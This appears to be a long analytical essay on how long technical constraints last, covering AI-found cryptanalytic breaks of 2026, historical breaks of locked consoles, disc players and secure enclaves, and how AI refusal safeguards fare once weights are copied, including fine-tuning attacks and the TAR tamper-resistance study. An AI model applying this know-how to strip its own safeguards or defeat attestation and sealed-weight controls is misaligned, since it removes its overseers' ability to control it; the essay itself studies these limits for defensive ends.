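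Two similar cases followed in 2026. Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a June claim that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time if four plausible heuristics held. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with language models. The step he tested succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at the smallest size and in none of 51 at the next, and he traced the problem to the fourth heuristic. In August, another author claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to lattice problems. Other researchers soon proved that the algorithm does not work, but Saarinen considers it an open question whether a fast one exists.

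### HAWK

NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its competition for additional signature schemes in May 2026. HAWK survived the June claim, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a real weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

A lattice is a regularly repeating grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's secret key describes such a grid using short, convenient directions, and its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the grid could reduce the problem to at most half its size, which would halve the number of security bits. Nobody had shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry. The attack that Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe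 in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* does so:

1. The attacker uses the public key to build a second lattice in which the symmetry appears as one of the shortest vectors.
2. They find that vector by repeatedly solving a smaller problem, which has 129 dimensions for HAWK-256.
3. They use the 2025 method to turn the symmetry into a key that can sign.

The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The estimates for the two full-size versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, and breaking either is still impractical. Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but by its own figures the full-size versions lost 28% and 37% of their bits of security.

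The model worked as a team of agents that exchanged messages. The first agent to consider the key idea rejected it as infeasible. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management.

The HAWK result was fairly easy to check because the attack runs from beginning to end. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the released program recovers the key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, signs a message with it, and verifies that NIST's reference software accepts the signature. The HAWK team confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

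Saarinen says HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients, and one of the designers, Ludo Pulles, had co-written the 2025 paper. Cong Ling, who helped write the failed June attack, wrote on NIST's public forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, and imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem humans have designed. But HAWK was a four-year-old scheme with an unusually new assumption, and much of its appeal came from the same algebraic structure that supplied the symmetry.

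### AES and other symmetric ciphers

AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known attacks take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

Mythos Preview sped up one kind of attack on seven rounds. The attacker builds a huge table of intermediate values and then looks for matches, trying 256 possibilities at one stage. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess among them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Anthropic estimates that, with some further savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits.

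The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker under the same key. At a billion billion encryptions per second, this would take about 1.3 million years.

The evidence for the attack on seven-round AES is less direct than for the one on HAWK, because nobody could run the full attack. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's code recovers a complete key only for a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, the code measures parts of the attack and projects the total from them. The model produced the main idea after about three days. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

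In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) agrees that new results on AES are rare enough to be noteworthy, but sees no threat to the cipher. He suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. I don't think this counts for much yet, since it comes from one model on a modest budget, but it fits AES's record over 25 years.

The same model got a stronger result on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 work. Anthropic says the new attack needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Its researchers can check the attack by testing whether it recovers a randomly chosen key, but they had not yet written up the full result. They also report a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, which competed with AES to become the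 standard. All of these ciphers have many more rounds than the attacks can break.

### How AI models perform across many schemes

Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly from four NIST competitions. Each model received a scheme's source code and had to write a program that broke it. Of the 49 schemes that people already knew how to break in practice, the models broke between 32 and 42. No model reproduced the attack on SIKE in the time allowed.

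The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack quick enough to run in the test. The models broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten of those breaks exploited mistakes in the designers' sample code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and only two, those of SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself.

SpoC encrypts and authenticates data on small devices. When the message and the extra data to authenticate are both empty, its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step. An attacker can then learn the whole internal state from two chosen queries and run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Two models found this attack independently. KINDI's designers left out a standard check because they believed they had proved it unnecessary. Their proof claimed that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a particular key, but Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts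 could too, and used this to recover the secret key. A published proof can therefore fail even if the hard problem it depends on remains hard.

### The November 2026 attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This result matters more for long-lived rules than HAWK does. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern keeps keys small and computation fast. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, describes the algorithm as quasi-polynomial. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks.

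To see why that matters, suppose that an older attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/8) steps and a quasi-polynomial one takes 2^(10(log₂ n)²). These formulas are made up, but their proportions are realistic. At n = 1,024 the older attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1000, so the new one is useless. Doubling n doubles the older attack's exponent to 256 but raises the new one's by only about a fifth, to 1210. Above about n = 15,500 the new attack takes fewer steps. A designer who made the lattice enormous to gain a margin for several centuries would get much less protection than expected.

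The real attack is impractical at today's sizes. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need at least 2^1000 qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives a figure of about the same size, a 302-digit number, but for operations rather than qubits.

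The review group expects the attack to improve soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, since a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort.

Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and three accompanying papers strengthened the case for them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. It also quotes Buterin's call for other mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup. The version of Christiano's controller that needs less computation would need one of these alternatives, because practical FHE schemes mostly use structured lattices. These findings don't affect hash-based signatures.

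### Does AI shorten the life of a scheme or make survivors stronger?

Several results from 2026 support the pessimistic view, in addition to the one on HAWK. Le, Bros and colleagues (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, had already cut the estimated security of one version of the SNOVA signature from 310 bits to 181. There were also several new attacks on McEliece, a public-key system from 1978 and one of the oldest still unbroken. According to Saarinen, most of them would take more than 2^256 steps against its standard parameters, and the most worrying one rests on unproved conjectures. With AI's help, he solved challenge problems with weaker parameters in minutes on a laptop. A prize contest had closed two years earlier with those problems unsolved.

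Scott Aaronson told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all current cryptography survived AI unscathed, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

The optimistic view is that designers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. HAWK failed before anyone depended on it, and cryptographic competitions are meant to catch such failures early. In Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Daniele Micciancio argues that AI makes attacks easier to find but will eventually lead to better cryptographic designs. A scheme that survives years of automated attack before adoption would deserve more trust than HAWK did in May 2026.

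Both views can be right, but about different systems. Every discovery eventually helps the defender if the scheme can be replaced. If it is sealed into a chip or a distributed program, the defender benefits only from discoveries made before sealing, while the adversary also benefits from later ones. A rule sealed in 2026 would still depend on 2026 cryptanalysis when attacked by the AI of 2300. The pessimistic view is therefore more persuasive for rules meant to be permanent. It is weakest for large symmetric ciphers and hash functions, where AI has so far only slightly reduced a large security margin.

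### What the record leaves out

Famous breaks make cryptography look more fragile than it is, because anyone compiling a table like the one above looks for schemes with a notable history. The entries to the competitions are a better sample. Of the 183 that Fluri and colleagues included, 47 (26%) have a practical break quick enough to run in their test. All of the broken entries except SIKE dropped out in the first or second round. The sample leaves out the winners other than AES, so it somewhat overstates the share of entries that were broken.

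Other omissions make the record look too good. Fluri and colleagues point out that many unbroken entries received little attention after their early elimination, so some may have practical flaws that nobody has looked for. The record also omits unpublished attacks. In 1974, IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but the company kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics published the method in 1990. AI companies may also have to choose whether to disclose attacks. The Standard relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

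AES's survival for 25 years is also only weak evidence that it will last for centuries. A cipher with a 50% chance of being broken in any 25-year period would have an even chance of surviving as long as AES has, but only a 1 in 4,096 chance of lasting 300 years. The real risk for AES may be far lower, because attackers have made so little progress against it, but that is a judgement about the mathematics rather than an inference from its age.

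### Requiring several schemes to fail together

A designer who can't be sure of any one scheme can combine several. For example, the chip could require two valid signatures on a rule file, one from a hash-based scheme and one from a lattice scheme, made with separate keys. Anyone who could forge the pair could also forge either signature alone. To attack a hash-based key, they would create their own lattice key, forge the pair, and keep the hash-based signature. The pair is therefore at least as hard to forge as a signature from the stronger scheme.

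A sender can combine two encryption schemes by first using a one-time pad to split the message into a random key and a scrambled message. The sender then encrypts the key with one scheme and the scrambled message with the other. An adversary who breaks only one scheme learns nothing about the message.

Hash functions combine less well. If a chip requires a file to match two hashes, an adversary who wants two interchangeable files must find two that collide in both hashes. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that for the usual designs, which process a file block by block, two 256-bit hashes together offer only about 135 bits of security against this, not 256. Requiring both hashes still protects the rule if one of the functions fails completely. The two signatures on a rule file should also use different hash functions, because a collision in a shared one would defeat both signatures.

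Prabhanjan Ananth and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under a standard assumption, a designer can also merge several candidate schemes for indistinguishability obfuscation into one that is secure if any of them is. In the 1980s, Leonid Levin had already combined all candidate one-way functions into a single function, which treats part of its input as a program and runs it on the rest for a limited number of steps. If any one-way function exists, Levin's is one-way too, in a weak sense that cryptographers know how to strengthen. It is useless in practice, because any good program appears in only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

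Combining schemes works best when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using schemes with different mathematical foundations. RSA and elliptic curves seemed to have separate foundations until Shor's algorithm broke both. Suppose each of three schemes has a 30% chance of being broken within a century. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are broken is 2.7%. If there is also a 5% chance of a discovery that breaks all of them together, the total rises to about 7.6%, and adding more schemes vulnerable to the same discovery could not bring it below 5%.

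## The record of locked devices in their owners' hands

A chip that requires two signatures from unrelated schemes gives no protection if its owner can make it skip the check. Film studios, console makers and chip companies have spent about thirty years trying to prevent that. They build the check and its keys into a device, then sell it to the people it is supposed to restrain. The results are the most direct evidence about trusted hardware, because the attackers own the device and can work on it for years.

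### How a device checks its own software

Secure boot begins with code that the owner can't rewrite. The factory etches a small program, called the boot ROM, into the processor, and burns a public key or its hash into the same chip. If the machine in the signed-rule example worked this way, it would start up as follows:

1. The processor runs the boot ROM before anything else.
2. The boot ROM loads the next program, the bootloader, and checks its signature against the built-in key. If the check fails, the machine stops.
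3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the control program and the rule file, then starts them.

An owner who changes "stop" to "continue" in the control program has altered a signed file, so the operating system rejects it. If the owner also alters the operating system, the bootloader rejects that. This chain of checks ends at the boot ROM, which the owner can't edit.

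Secure boot makes a machine refuse altered software, but it doesn't tell anyone elsewhere what the machine is running. Remote attestation does. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a register R inside a security chip:

R_new = H(R_old followed by the program's hash),

where H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every program the machine loaded, in order. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a distant server is running its AI model with the filter in place. The developer sends the server a fresh random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with an attestation key that never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for the key. The developer then compares the value with the one that the approved software would produce.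 The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

Sealed storage comes closest to ensuring that no unprotected copy exists. The developer encrypts the model's weights and gives the key to the security chip, which releases it only when the register's value matches the approved software. If the operator starts the machine with an altered filter, the value is different and the weights stay unreadable. Copying the disk to another machine doesn't help, because that machine's chip doesn't have the key.

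However, the chip has to send the key to the processor. In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roth recorded the key to a laptop's encrypted disk as it passed, unencrypted, along the wires between the security chip and the processor. He needed 43 seconds and a device that cost less than $10. Manufacturers can prevent this particular attack by putting both parts on one chip.

### Films on disc

Every DVD player must decrypt films, so every player contains a key. The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected DVDs from 1996, gave manufacturers different player keys. Each disc had its own key and stored about 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key. In October 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that copied films off the discs. They had a player key from a software player whose maker had failed to hide the key.

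Within weeks Frank Stevenson showed that the leak hadn't been necessary. CSS used 40-bit keys, partly because of US limits on exporting encryption, and flaws in the cipher's design made it far weaker than the key length implied, so a home computer could find a disc's key in seconds.

Blu-ray and HD DVD arrived in 2006 with a new copy-protection system, AACS, which uses AES with 128-bit keys. Nobody broke AES, but before the end of the year someone using the name muslix64 had found the keys to HD DVD films in the memory of a PC that was playing them. The first Blu-ray keys followed within weeks. The designers of AACS had expected leaks and could make new discs unreadable to any player whose key had leaked. They did so in 2007, but attackers had a replacement key about a week before the new discs were due in shops. Revocation also couldn't protect films already sold, because the old keys still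 opened those discs. It would also fail to protect a rule sealed into copies that people already have.

### Keys hidden inside software

Attackers first broke both AACS and CSS through programs on ordinary PCs. White-box cryptography tries to hide a key inside a program that the attacker can read and run. It is a practical relative of obfuscation but has no comparable security proofs. Streaming services and mobile payment apps use it. The first white-box version of AES was published in 2003, and researchers broke it in 2004.

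Four public contests have since tested whether anyone can do better. Designers submitted programs with a key inside, and anyone could try to extract it. Attackers recovered the key from all 265 entries. The 2017 and 2019 contests used AES. Attackers broke all 94 entries in 2017 during the contest. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the best lasted 28 days. Three of the 27 entries in 2019 survived the contest, but attackers broke them 51 days after publication. The 2021 and 2024 contests asked for programs that hid an elliptic-curve signing key. Attackers broke all 97 entries in 2021 within two days, and the best of the 47 entries in 2024 lasted almost five days.

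They did this without breaking AES. One widely used method, which Joppe Bos and colleagues published in 2016, records the values a program handles while it encrypts many different inputs. The attacker guesses one byte of the key, calculates what some intermediate value should be for each input if the guess is right, and looks for that pattern in the recording. Only the right guess matches consistently. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so the attacker tests at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128, often without understanding how the designer disguised the program.

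The contests provide little evidence about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), because entries had to be small and run quickly, and no known iO scheme could have qualified. They do show that the alternatives small and fast enough to qualify provide poor security.

### Game consoles

Console makers have an easier task than film studios, since they design both the hardware and the software and needn't support players on ordinary PCs. Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from November 2006, was supposed to run only software with Sony's signature. Sony used an elliptic-curve scheme in which the signer needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. Let d be the secret key and z the hash of the file. The signer computes a number r from k, and publishes r along with a number s that satisfies

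s × k = z + r × d.

Each signature satisfies the equation sk = z + rd, where s, z and r are public, d is the secret key, and k is a secret number that should change with every signature. A single equation can't determine both k and d, but Sony's signing software used the same k every time. Suppose two signed files give the equations 5k = 1 + 2d and 6k = 4 + 2d. Subtracting the first from the second gives k = 3, so d = 7. (Real signatures use remainders after division by a large prime, but the argument is the same.) A group called fail0verflow announced Sony's mistake in December 2010, and George Hotz published one of the secret keys days later. Sony couldn't simply revoke the exposed keys, because consoles would then have rejected the games it had already signed with them.

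Microsoft's Xbox One lasted much longer, from its release in November 2013 until its boot protection was broken in March 2026. According to Pure Xbox (2026), Microsoft engineer Tony Chen gave a talk in 2019 on how his team had improved on earlier consoles. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists some of the defences, including disabled debugging connections and random delays that make it hard to time an attack. The whole design relied on the boot ROM staying secure.

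The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen attacked the Xbox One's boot ROM by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage, which can make a processor skip or garble an instruction. According to an account quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), he used one such glitch to make the processor skip the code that sets up memory protection and another to divert it to data he controlled. The attack didn't need a programming error in the boot ROM, because the processor didn't execute the program as written.

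A glitch rarely lands at the right moment, and Semiconductor Engineering estimates that finding the timing took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Each restart returned the console to the same initial state, a physical version of rewinding. TechSpot calls the result the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that Microsoft can't patch it, though it works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. Those limits matter less for an AI model with sealed weights than for game sales, because an adversary who gets the weights out of one machine can copy them to any other.

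### What failed

| System | On sale | Publicly broken | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1996 | 1999 | Key exposed in a software player; the cipher was also weak |
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Key read from the wires between two chips |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2007 | Faulty code; a glitch attack followed in 2011 |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray | 2006 | 2006–07 | Keys read from a PC's memory |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Signing error that revealed secret keys |
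| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Voltage glitches |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Faulty code in the boot ROM |

In three of these seven cases, attackers found a key that the device or player had exposed. In another three they exploited a programming error, and in the remaining one they physically disturbed the chip. The categories overlap, since getting the Xbox's key also required physical access and Sony's error revealed its keys. DVD is the only case where the cipher was broken, and only after the leak. When Microsoft repaired the first Xbox, it made a cryptographic mistake by using a cipher called TEA as a hash function, although cryptographers had already published a weakness that makes TEA unsuitable for that purpose.

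Longer keys would have prevented almost none of these attacks. A break of AES or RSA would be widely reported, but attackers have had little reason to attempt one while there were easier ways into the devices.

### Processors that hide data from their owners

Confidential computing is meant to stop cloud providers from reading the data of companies that rent their servers. The processor runs the customer's program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or TEE, and encrypts whatever the program stores in main memory. Attestation lets the customer check that the isolation is genuine. Intel sells this as SGX and TDX, AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a version for AI chips. A developer could use such a server to run an AI model without letting the operator read the weights or remove the filter.

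Researchers had found ways around these systems long before 2025. *SGX.fail* reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks on nearly every TEE deployment. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the wires to the memory could learn which addresses a protected program used and infer some of its secrets from the pattern.

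Three attacks in autumn 2025 went much further. In all of them, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory. For one of them, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than €50. It redirects the processor to the wrong part of the memory, giving the attacker access to protected data. Intel and AMD had blocked a related attack by the same team in 2024 by checking the memory for such redirection, but the new board can behave normally during the check and start redirecting afterwards. KU Leuven's researchers say a maintenance worker at a data centre could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

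WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the parts at under $1,000. The same group extended the attack to newer memory as TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Both attacks work because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. If a 0 at one address always appears as 7F and a 1 as C2, an attacker who knows this can read every later value there without finding the encryption key.

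Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to obtain Intel's attestation keys. They watched a processor make one signature, built up a dictionary of encrypted values, and recovered the secret number k piece by piece. They then used the equation that exposed Sony's key, which gives d from a single signature once k is known. With the key, an attacker can forge attestations for a machine that has no protection, while customers see a fully trusted status. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that an attacker with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code in the open.

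Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check indirectly, by presenting an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection. They also extracted a signing key from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors, and the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that relied on SGX to keep contracts private.

Besides physical access, the attack requires control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. Earlier researchers estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call this a large overestimate and say hobbyists can carry out the attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Another published attack on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors requires no physical access, only software on the host machine, and its discoverers report that it always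 succeeds.

### Why the makers call these attacks out of scope

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had said of the two earlier attacks that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against alteration or replay. It points out that it published this limitation in 2021. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and says it plans no mitigations. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access, even though the company considers that one outside its threat model too.

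Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. The makers' position is reasonable where customers trust the building and worry mainly about hackers, but not where the machine's owner is the adversary. Some of the blockchain services that Chuang and colleagues attacked let anyone join with a server at home, and attestation was the only safeguard against that person.

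The weakness results partly from a commercial choice. Intel's earlier PC chips protected up to 512 megabytes of memory against alteration and replay. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a weaker method. An optional mode on newer Intel processors helps against Battering RAM, but Chuang and colleagues report that no update can change the encryption in current chips. Services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only particular processors they know to be in one. Both remedies rely on guards and locked doors to keep the operator away from the hardware.

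### Could provably safe hardware do better?

These failures came from particular designs, and a much better design might not share them. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof could restrain even a superintelligent AI, because no amount of intelligence lets anyone do what is provably impossible. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

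1. A computer has a finite number of states. If no proof exists that it is safe in some respect, then some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One widely used proof checker is only 300 lines of code. People could let an untrusted AI search for the proof, and would need to understand only the checker and the statement being proved.
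3. Secure hardware could refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a valid proof that it obeys the rules.
4. Sensors could detect attempts to open or disturb the hardware, and the device would then erase its keys.

Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Networked devices could also send one another warnings. Nobody has built such a system. They also expect that most of the programs it runs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI can translate what a network has learned into ordinary code, but until someone does this for a powerful model, the scheme can't run today's kind of AI.

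Proving the software correct would have prevented some of the failures in the table. Sony's repeated k and the Switch's faulty boot ROM were both software errors that a correct proof would have exposed before release. Such proofs are possible for small systems. Researchers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, although it took an enormous effort.

The main objection is that a proof covers a mathematical model of a device, while the adversary has the device itself. If Microsoft had proved the Xbox One's boot ROM correct, the proof would have shown that the console runs only signed software as long as the processor executes each instruction as specified. Gaasedelen's glitches made the processor violate that condition. The attack on AMD's processors exploited a similar gap between model and device. Programmers had written the signing code to take the same time whatever the key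 was, which defeats an attacker who measures timing but not one who watches the memory. A factory can also introduce such a gap. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a demonstration in which researchers hid a tiny capacitor in a chip. Repeating a rare instruction often enough charged the capacitor and opened a back door that was not in the design.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AI is feasible. He pointed out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a smaller problem for a chip than known physics that the designer left out, such as the effects of voltage, heat and radio waves, which have already caused plenty of trouble.

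Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a computation can only approximate a physical system, and they list bounding the error as an open research problem. Their best reply is to enlarge the model. Designers could include the supply voltage and prove that, whatever the voltage does, the chip either works correctly or erases its keys. They could do the same for temperature, radiation and so on. Each addition would remove a whole class of attacks rather than one known example, which is much better than the usual practice of patching devices after somebody breaks them.

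I think the reply describes a convincing way to make hardware much harder to attack, but not a way to keep it secure permanently. The designers would have to think of every physical effect that matters, and they couldn't learn from the proof which ones they had missed. Paul Kocher published the first attack based on a device's timing in 1996, and he and colleagues published one based on power consumption a few years later. Many devices already in use were vulnerable to both. As with a sealed cipher, any such discovery made after sealing would help only the adversary.

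### AI chips that enforce rules

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several rules that AI chips could enforce. A program might carry an expiry date, which the chip would check against its own clock. A chip might work only in certain places, or only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could shut down every system that depended on the tokens by withholding them. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more detailed design, in which a second processor monitors the AI chip and blocks forbidden uses. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both, and opening it would disable the device.

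Such a chip could enforce a rule for as long as it resists tampering, but the token system gives control to whoever issues the tokens. The key that signs them is as much a weak point as an update key. If the issuer disappears, every chip stops, and the rule remains unbroken only because nothing is running. The chip also can't restrain an AI model that someone has copied to other hardware, unless the model's weights are unusable without the chip.

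If a device erases its keys when it detects tampering, an adversary who can't take it over may still be able to destroy it by setting off its sensors, as Tegmark and Omohundro concede. Even without an attack, a device with a 1% chance each year of wiping itself by mistake has only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. The owner could keep spares, but each spare would give an adversary another device to practise on. More tolerant sensors would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. An Xbox One chip that erased its keys after a hundred suspicious restarts would have frustrated Gaasedelen, but it would also have ruined the consoles of customers with an unreliable power supply.

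### How far to trust this record

Most of these devices were cheap. A console sells for a few hundred dollars, often with little or no profit on the hardware, and has to survive years in a family living room. Its maker mainly needs to protect game sales for the first few years, so the Xbox One may count as a complete success by Microsoft's standards. A government that wanted to fix a rule for centuries could spend millions on each device. Devices that stay secure also get little attention until somebody breaks them.

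Other biases make locked devices look stronger than they are. As with ciphers, some attackers never publish their methods. A device can also go unbroken because few people want to attack it. From 2016 Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in an official developer mode, which removed a common motive for breaking the console. No console has faced an adversary with a state's budget and a century to attack it.

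The IBM 4758, a security module that banks used from the late 1990s, is closer to what a determined designer might build. A fine mesh surrounded its electronics, with sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation, and it erased its keys if anyone tried to get in. There seems to be no published attack that got through the casing. But in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys by sending a sequence of permitted commands to the software IBM supplied with it. IBM corrected the software. The module also needed a battery to run its sensors and keep its keys in memory, so it lost the keys if nobody replaced the battery in time.

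## Experiments on AI constraints after the model is copied

An AI model's weights are a file, and whoever has the file can copy it and change any number in it. A developer can't put a casing like the IBM 4758's around a file. How much of the developer's constraint survives depends on where the developer put the constraint.

### Four places for a constraint

Suppose again that the rule is "toxin recipes: refuse". The developer could enforce it in any of four places.

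| Place | How it blocks a recipe | After someone copies the weight file |
|---|---|---|
| The service around the model | The developer's server checks questions and answers | The check stays behind on the server |
| The trained weights | Training has taught the model to refuse | The copy refuses too, until its new operator trains it not to |
| The training data | The model never saw texts about making toxins | The copy has the same gap, until its new operator fills it |
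| A key or chip | The weights don't work without it | The copy is useless until its new operator gets the key or chip |

A developer has the most control over a model while it runs on the developer's own machines, where staff can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve the filters. A copy of the model's weights includes none of these controls. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that controls on inputs and outputs can't constrain people who run an open-weight model themselves. Filters have limits even on the developer's own server. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved under a cryptographic assumption that, for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful request.

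### Training a model to resist further training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Someone who has the weights can train it further to comply instead. Researchers measure the effort this takes in training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer.

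Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a model that would withstand such training. Their method, TAR, prepares the model by attacking it in advance:

1. Start with a model that an existing method has made bad at answering dangerous questions.
2. Attack a copy by training it for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
3. Measure how much the copy has recovered.
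4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, without losing general ability.
5. Repeat this with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in total.

Formally, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

a × (average of L(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b × K(θ).

L is low when the attacked copy can do little better than guess at dangerous text, and K is low when the original model still performs well on everything else. The constants a and b set the relative weight of L and K.

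The researchers applied TAR to a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, then ran up to 26 attacks on it, usually of 500 steps each. They tested the model's knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge. The scores after attack are averages over all attacks.

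| Subject | No safeguard | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR looked like a big improvement, although the model lost some general ability. In the biosecurity version, the model's score on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR worked less well for training a model to refuse harmful requests. After further training, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

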